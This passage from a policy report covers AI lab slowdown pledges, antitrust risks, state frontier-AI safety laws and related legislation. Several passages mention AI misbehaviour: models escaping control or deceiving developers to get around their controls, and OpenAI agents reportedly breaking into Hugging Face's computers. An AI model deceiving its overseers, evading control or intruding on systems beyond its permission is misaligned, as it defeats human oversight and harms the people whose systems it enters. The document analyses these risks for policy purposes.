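But a lab may not sign even though signing carries no risk. If it expects another lab to refuse, it gets 0 whether or not it signs, so a small legal bill or an annoyed investor is enough to deter it. It could therefore be reasonable for all three labs to sign or for all three to refuse.

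In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract. A sponsor promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few sign for the contract to take effect. With a bonus of 5, a lab that signs gets 5 if another lab refuses and 30 if none does, while a lab that doesn't sign gets 0 either way. Signing is now better whatever the others do, which is what "dominant" means in game theory. If all three labs see this, they all sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

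The contract works here only if it requires every lab to sign. If two signatures were enough, a lab that expected the other two to sign would stay out and collect 50 instead of 30. But requiring every signature lets any one lab block the deal. The sponsor also needs a lot of money, because only a very large bonus would interest a company worth a trillion dollars. And labs that doubted the deal would hold could arrange for one of them to refuse, then split the bonus among themselves.

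Neither contract helps much after everyone has signed. A lab can then get 50 by secretly racing or 30 by complying, so it gains 20 by cheating. To deter this, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 20. The penalty therefore has to be at least 40 if the others would catch a cheat half the time, or 200 if they would catch it one time in ten.

The prospect of losing the deal can itself deter cheating. Suppose a lab gains 20 by cheating once, but if the others find out, they go back to racing and the lab loses 30 in every later period the deal would have lasted. If the deal would have lasted one more period, the chance of detection has to be at least about 67% to deter cheating. If it would have lasted four, the chance has to be at least about 17%. A lab that thinks the next model will settle the race expects no later periods, so the threat of ending the deal doesn't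 deter it.

Whether a pledge holds therefore depends partly on how much developers believe winning is worth. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In the model, an agreement is rational in fewer situations when the winner's advantage is bigger. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If racing while the others slowed were worth 150 rather than 50, the temptation in the example would rise from 20 to 120.

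### Seeing whether a rival has slowed

The same article compares Amodei's plan with arms control. The 1963 test-ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. Later treaties capped the number of missiles, which satellites can count. AI training is harder to detect because, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions.

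Anthropic's own delay shows the difficulty. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The post still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law thus gives investors and other readers of the prospectus some assurance about what Anthropic has already done, but it wouldn't stop the company from changing its plans and saying so.

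Embedded evaluators could do more. In the invented example, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty from 200 to 40, so good evaluators might make an agreement workable with penalties that companies would accept. But they would need permission to tell the other signatories quickly about a breach. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish would be little use to a rival deciding whether to keep slowing down. METR's terms at Anthropic allow it to publish its findings on the company's practices.

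Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as breaking the rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety, which can be hard to distinguish from capability research. The same problem made OpenAI's computing pledge so hard to check.

### Companies and countries that stay out

If a pledge takes effect only when every rival signs it, the least willing developer can block it. Tech Trenches criticizes an Anthropic pledge of June 2026, which applied only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". A narrower condition, such as the agreement of the three or four leading developers, is easier to meet, but those developers then have to accept that others may catch up. How much time they can lose without being overtaken depends on their lead. They can lose a few months and stay ahead if the nearest outsider is eight months behind, but not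 if it is two months behind.

Chinese developers are the most obvious outsiders. Chinese state media attacked the plan as an attempt to keep China down and exclude it from governing AI, in the Global Times' description, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The reaction isn't surprising, because Amodei wants American companies to slow down while export controls and protection against theft hold back their Chinese rivals. Such controls may lengthen the American lead and so make it easier to slow down. But in the race model that The New Indian Express describes, a trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On that view, sharing evidence of accidents with China would do more for an agreement than restricting its hardware. The White House has at least set up a hotline with Beijing for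 reporting incidents.

### Matching downwards

A clause like OpenAI's protects a careful company from being undercut, but it can also let one rival's weak safeguards lead other companies to weaken theirs. Suppose two developers each have such a clause and safeguards that score 8 out of 10. If a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3, the first two can lower theirs to just above 3 without breaking a promise.

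OpenAI's requirement that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk is meant to prevent this. How well it works depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so once a poorly safeguarded one is freely available, weakening the safeguards on others may add little risk. With loss of control, each system is a separate source of danger. If three developers' systems have independent 1%, 1% and 5% chances of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 7%. If the two more careful developers relax their safeguards until their systems also have a 5% chance, the total rises to about 14%. A developer could therefore make things much worse while truthfully saying that it had only matched a risk the world already faced.

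Companies will also disagree about whether the condition has been met. Whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" depends partly on its security, which it has good reasons to keep secret. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI makes the judgement, and a company that wants to loosen its rules will be tempted to underrate its rivals' safeguards.

Coordinated pausing with a single auditor would largely avoid this, since one body's test result would settle the matter for everyone. Embedded evaluators have already moved slightly towards that role. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply once AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. If the two measures are comparable, an outside body has reported that Anthropic is close to its own threshold, though the company still decides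 whether it has crossed it.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

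Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court answered that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Companies can't decide for themselves that their market needs less competition, although Congress can.

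An agreement to improve products more slowly can restrain competition even if it doesn't mention prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The AI developers want to hold back a danger rather than a safeguard, but they too would be agreeing with rivals to limit how good their products are. Shared testing methods or warnings about accidents are much easier to defend, because they leave each company free to compete.

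Assurance contracts create a problem under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies to agreements. A company that slows down on its own has agreed to nothing, even if it hopes others will copy it, but a contract that takes effect only when every rival signs is an agreement between competitors. The exchange of promises that removes the economic risk of signing also supplies the agreement that section 1 requires.

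### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so reduced the value of subscriptions. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

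The complaint relies on what the executives said in public, not on leaked documents, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that carrying on without one shows intent.

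The engineers argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, which closely follows their case. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, a kind of request that antitrust law generally protects.

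The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and praising a rival's essay isn't necessarily one. Lehane's remark may help them more, but much depends on what the companies discussed. Subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Several of the year's training pauses followed accidents, and each company had its own reasons for those pauses. Altman's statement that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" is less helpful to the defence, though he could have been describing what OpenAI would do alone.

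The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October, and the judge refused to let it separate, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

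### Whether a waiver would help

Altman was probably right that much of the work could start without a waiver. A company needs nobody's permission to admit evaluators, test its models for longer or delay its own training. Amodei was probably also right to ask for protection for talks about the pace of development, where the legal risk is highest.

A waiver from the administration would give limited protection. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and a later administration can take a different view. In 1940 the Supreme Court held oil companies liable for propping up prices even though federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages, long enough for the government to change. Relying on an official's approval would therefore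 expose developers to the same kind of policy reversal as relying on an executive order. An exemption from Congress would be much safer, but it hasn't passed one, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Others object to the waiver on principle because they fear something close to a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to compete less. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in his reply to Amodei that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules behind a waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Gomez has his own interests as the head of a smaller rival, but the concern is reasonable. In the invented example, each lab gains 30 when all three slow down. An outsider who saw only the signatures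 couldn't tell whether that gain came from a lower risk of disaster, which benefits everyone, or from spending less on research while charging customers the same.

Legislation would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey a law haven't agreed on anything with each other. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A law would also bind developers that would never have signed a pledge, though a later Congress could repeal it.

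A court could have a similar effect. In November four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Tom's Guide reports in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Four of those companies are also being sued for agreeing to slow down.

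## State laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a deception case from the FTC. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also let the state seek fines from the largest developers. The law lets each company choose its own safeguards but requires it to publish its choices and follow them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect in stages from January 2027.

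### How SB 53 turns a document into a duty

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones need a framework.

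The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. For a large developer, the process works as follows:

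1. The company writes a framework and publishes it on its website. The framework explains how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use.
2. The company must "implement" and "comply with" the framework.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under the framework.
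4. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.
5. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
6. If it breaks the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Nobody else can sue for the penalty.

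These frameworks differ from voluntary pledges mainly because developers have a duty to comply with them. METR describes the commitments in them as legally binding. A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to customers.

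SB 53 gives no official a routine right to inspect a company, so the attorney general relies heavily on employees to find out about violations. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### What New York and Illinois add

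The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares most of these provisions with California's law, including the thresholds, the duty to comply and the 30 days for publishing changes. It requires a description "in detail" and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they share the office's costs. The office can write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York therefore has a specialist regulator with its own funding, which California doesn't have.

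Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a significant new obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

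| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

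Most of Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* takes effect in January 2027, but its framework requirement starts a year later. Developers that also operate in California will already have a framework by then, so their main new expense is the required audit.

A state can weaken a rule before anyone has to obey it, as New York did with the RAISE Act. The original act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed for the cut, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest".

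### The company writes the standard

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. For example, SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" the use of outside evaluators. A company could probably comply by writing that it hires them when its managers think they would be useful. An Illinois auditor would then check whether the company had followed that policy, not whether the policy was adequate.

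SB 53 also allows a company to lower its standard at any time. The company has 30 days after the change to publish it, so it could weaken a safeguard up to a month before telling the public. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and immediately published the new policy and its reasons. SB 53 would not have required it to publish so soon, even if the promise had been part of a binding framework.

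The law mostly prevents a company from abandoning a safeguard secretly. This is useful because staff, customers and journalists can react to a published change, and a company may keep a safeguard rather than explain in writing why it wants to drop one. But a company willing to take the criticism can still drop the safeguard. California's legislature seems to have understood this, since it wrote that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

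New York's new office might narrow the gap by writing rules that define "in detail". It is much less clear whether the office could require particular safeguards.

### Anthropic's two documents

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to leave its more ambitious promises out of that document. Anthropic did something like this on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presented a new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the company's legal duties. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53, though it said it had long wanted a federal framework.

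A good argument for keeping the two documents separate is that a company can set ambitious goals in one and make firm promises in the other. A safety team can't know whether it will reach a difficult research goal, and a lawyer who expects a fine for failure will ask the team to set an easier one. Separation also gives regulators a shorter text with clearer duties.

Over time, a company could add each new safeguard to its voluntary policy and leave its more cautious binding framework unchanged. The public would then be reading promises that the attorney general could not enforce.

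A company therefore seems justified in leaving goals it may be unable to meet out of the binding document, but the omission seems hard to defend for safeguards it already runs. Anthropic knows what those safeguards cost and whether they work, so uncertainty is no reason to leave them out. An outsider could check for such omissions by listing the safeguards in use and marking which of the two documents requires each one.

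SB 53 applies to a frontier developer's voluntary policy in one way, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. That rule isn't limited to the framework. If a company claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, the attorney general could argue that the claim broke the law, but the company could still drop the policy openly.

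### What a $1 million penalty can do

Large frontier developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. In the earlier invented example, a firm saves 80 a year by dropping a safeguard when its rivals have dropped theirs. If those units are millions of dollars, the firm would be $79 million better off even if it were sure to be fined $1 million.

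A state could seek a larger total penalty by proving several violations. Cancelling the saving would take 80 violations at the maximum penalty under SB 53, and 28 under New York's higher penalties. But SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. A missing safeguard could count as one violation that lasts a year, or as a new violation with every model the company releases.

If the penalty were instead $1 million for each day of a violation, a year-long violation could cost a developer $365 million. Even a 22% chance of paying that much would outweigh what the developer saved by violating its framework.

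But breaking the law has costs beyond the fine. A court finding that a company ignored its own safety framework could help people who sue it for negligence, and might alarm investors and business customers. Suppose these other costs come to 60. The company would then keep the safeguard only if it expected its rivals to keep theirs, as in the opening example. A law that binds every large developer gives the company more reason to expect this, provided that its rivals' frameworks promise the safeguard too.

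Raising the penalty wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that a company can avoid any penalty by amending its framework before dropping a safeguard. A very high penalty might even weaken frameworks, since companies would avoid specific promises that could expose them to it. High penalties work well only if the law also sets a minimum standard that companies can't rewrite.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

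The best-known allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating that framework and therefore the law.

The Midas Project said that once a model reached the High level, the framework required OpenAI to have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

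OpenAI disputed this, Fortune reported. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that its tests didn't suggest GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

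The watchdog's claim is only an allegation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. But the dispute shows how much a company can gain from writing its own rules loosely. If OpenAI's reading is right, the release was lawful. Even if it is wrong, OpenAI can argue that the sentence was unclear and its reading was reasonable, and then rewrite the sentence. A judge might not accept that argument, because courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

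An auditor like the one Illinois will require could have raised the question before the release if the previous year's audit had tested that part of the framework. OpenAI would then have had to settle what the sentence meant when no product release depended on the answer.

The reporting rules also have a gap. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. If agents break into another company's computers without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, the developer may not have to report the break-in as a critical safety incident.

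### Pressure from Washington

The state laws don't depend on any federal rule, so they can give a developer a reason to keep a safeguard after the federal government has lost interest. The Trump administration has tried to weaken these laws in several ways without an act of Congress.

The executive order of December 2025 created the task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no power to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI rules, and EPIC objected that the FTC had no such authority either.

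A state may weaken a challenged law before a court rules on it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's criticism that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Any company that had already paid for the testing had done work that the law no longer required.

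Utah dropped HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that resembled SB 53, after receiving a letter. The bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if they ran large chatbots that minors might use. It would also have required them to report safety incidents within 15 days and allowed whistleblowers to sue.

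On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. It probably worked because the legislators belonged to the president's party, so the same approach would probably be less effective in California, New York or Illinois. Fiefia unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

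### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has far more power over state laws than the president does, because a federal statute can displace, or "preempt," them. A clause in SB 53 provides that the act doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a narrower, three-year ban in a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the ban focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption as written made it worse than nothing.

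On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which is stronger than the state laws in several respects (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would no longer write the whole standard themselves. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need an annual audit, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

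The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test is vague, but an outsider would apply it, which none of the state laws provides for. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

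The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause seems to cover existing laws, since the summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of its targets. Ordinary liability law, rules for companies that use AI and laws protecting minors would remain in force.

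A developer would then depend on a single rule. If Congress later repealed the whole act, SB 53 could apply again, because the repeal would also remove the preemption clause. But if Congress kept the preemption clause and weakened the duties, or if the Commerce Department failed to enforce them, no state could fill the gap.

### One national rule, or a floor

The industry wants federal preemption because it doesn't want to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that states may define AI products differently and that the cost falls hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave states with difficult rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they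 can use to do it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 of them became law.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate reflects what AI adoption might be worth much more than what it costs to comply with state laws.

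The argument that state rules are inconsistent is persuasive for AI law in general but fairly weak for frontier safety. The three state laws have nearly the same definitions and apply their main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common regulatory model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this model as the basis for a national standard built up from state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A developer that follows the strictest version of each duty can comply with all three laws.

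State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress hadn't. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks these laws address. He mainly wants to protect state laws on matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

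On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in force. Butler had argued for something similar, with Congress matching the strongest protections that states have already adopted.

This difference can affect whether a firm installs a safeguard early. The firm in the opening example does so only if it thinks the rule has at least an 83% chance of surviving. Suppose a federal law and a California law each have a 60% chance of surviving, and either would be enough to make the safeguard worth having. The firm waits if the federal law replaces California's. If both remain in force and their chances of surviving are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one survives, which is just enough for the firm to go ahead.

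In practice the two wouldn't be fully independent, because the same lobbying or election can affect both. Supporters of a single rule could also argue that a bipartisan national law would last longer than a contested one. If the national law had an 85% chance of surviving, the firm would invest even without California's law.

A federal floor also needs a test for which state laws are stricter. A state could give developers more time to report incidents than federal law does but demand tougher audits. A court that compared the laws as a whole might keep both state provisions, while one that compared them duty by duty would keep only the audits. Until the courts settled this, a developer wouldn't know exactly which state duties still applied.

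By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. The House had referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, which would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the revision and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before January must start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law and most of Illinois' are due to take effect on 1 January.

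### Companies that prepared early in Europe

Companies that prepare for a regulation on time can see its deadline postponed, as happened under the EU's AI Act. Its strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, amendments took effect that moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the new dates.

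A practical reason for the EU's delay was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The delay didn't apply to the main duties for general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025. It therefore hurt companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions more than it hurt frontier developers in their main business.

A delay is less damaging than a repeal because the safeguard will eventually be useful, but it still costs firms that complied early. In the invented example, a firm that installed its safeguard for the original date would now run it for 16 months before the law requires it. Running it costs 80 a year, including sales lost to rivals that waited, so the 16 months cost about 107, more than the 100 the firm paid to install it. If switching the safeguard off meant paying 120 for a retrofit later, the firm would keep it running only if it thought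 the new date had at least an 89% chance of holding. Many firms would put the chance lower after a delay that came six days before the deadline.

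## Agreements signed with states: carmakers in California and OpenAI's restructuring

Companies that prepared for Europe's original deadline had no say when the EU moved it. A signed agreement offers more protection because neither side can change the terms alone. California has used such agreements to get companies to promise more than other laws required. Starting in 2019, several carmakers agreed to cut emissions faster than weakened federal rules required, and in October 2025 OpenAI accepted conditions from California and Delaware so that it could restructure. Unlike the White House when it negotiated its 2026 accord, the states had something to bargain with. California could offer carmakers easier terms than its own rules, and California and Delaware could have gone to court to block OpenAI's plans.

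### What the carmakers promised

American states generally can't set emission standards for new cars. California can, if the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states may then adopt its rules. Seventeen had done so by 2022 (Office of the Governor of California, *ICYMI*, 2022).

In 2012 the Obama administration set standards that tightened every year until 2025. The first Trump administration planned to relax them and revoke California's waiver. In July 2019, while those plans were still pending, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on a framework with the state's air regulator. *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers* (Cooke, 2019) put their share of US car sales at 30%. Volvo joined later, and all five companies finalised separate contracts in August 2020. Courthouse News Service reported that the contracts would cover model years 2021 to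 2026.

The carmakers promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars by 3.7% a year, starting with model year 2022. Up to one percentage point of each year's cut could come from credits for electric and other advanced cars. DieselNet's *California finalizes fuel efficiency agreements with five automakers* (2020) places the agreements closer to the Obama-era rules than to the relaxed rules.

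| Standard | Yearly cut in emissions | Average fuel economy |
|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2012 | Nearly 5% | 55 miles per gallon by 2025 |
| Agreements with California | 3.7% | About 51 miles per gallon by 2026 |
| Trump administration, 2020 | 1.5% | 40 miles per gallon by 2026 |

Over five years, cuts of 3.7% a year reduce emissions by 17%, and cuts of 1.5% reduce them by 7%.

California gained cleaner cars nationwide, including in states that had never adopted its rules. In return, the carmakers got an extra year and more flexibility, and they avoided the stricter rules that might have applied if the state had won in court, according to IVN's *Five Automakers Finalize Deal with California to Clean Up Car Emissions*. They also had to commit to the regulator's "legal authority", according to The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020). That made it awkward for them to support the federal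 government's case against the state, which General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported in 2019.

The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, promoted the deal as a source of certainty. It said in *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards* that carmakers needed certainty in order to invest. A hypothetical example shows why a carmaker might pay for certainty. Suppose preparing for a strict standard costs 100, preparing for a weak one costs 40, and the two standards are equally likely. If the carmaker prepares for the weak standard and the strict one is adopted, redesigning its cars brings the total to 120. Preparing for the weak standard therefore costs 80 on average, while preparing for the strict one costs 100. A deal on an intermediate standard that costs 75 to meet is cheaper than either.

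A deal like this removes the company's reason to delay spending, without any payment from the state. The company gives up the chance of a very weak rule in exchange for the state giving up the chance of a very strict one. But California could make promises only about its own rules. In December 2021 the Biden administration set stricter federal standards for model years 2023 to 2026, and the five carmakers had to meet those too.

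### The antitrust inquiry

The federal government attacked the deal almost immediately. In August 2019 the Justice Department began investigating whether the first four carmakers had broken competition law by agreeing with one another on emissions. In September the EPA withdrew California's waiver for greenhouse gases.

The Justice Department closed its inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a career lawyer in its antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The inquiry may still have discouraged other carmakers from joining the deal. In August 2019, the press reported that Mercedes-Benz was close to joining, but it never signed.

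The five carmakers that signed made their final promises to a regulator. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* describes the contracts as individual and bilateral. A company's promise to a state is harder to portray as a cartel than a promise to its rivals. AI developers that fear antitrust suits over a joint slowdown could copy this structure, though they would still risk a suit if they agreed on the terms among themselves first.

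### What kept the five carmakers in line

The contracts had little independent effect for most of their term. They clearly required more than federal law for the 2021 and 2022 models, but the Biden administration's rules required roughly as much or more for later models. The EPA also restored California's waiver in March 2022.

Federal policy changed direction again in 2025. In June Congress and Trump revoked California's permission for a newer rule, which required carmakers to sell a rising share of electric cars from model year 2026. In July a tax law cut the fines for missing fuel economy targets to zero, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then the carmakers were already selling the last model year that the contracts covered.

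Product plans therefore explain what the companies sold in that last year better than the contracts do. Carmakers design a model years before they sell it, so they had settled most of the engineering for their 2026 cars before the rules disappeared. Changing the plans then would also have cost money.

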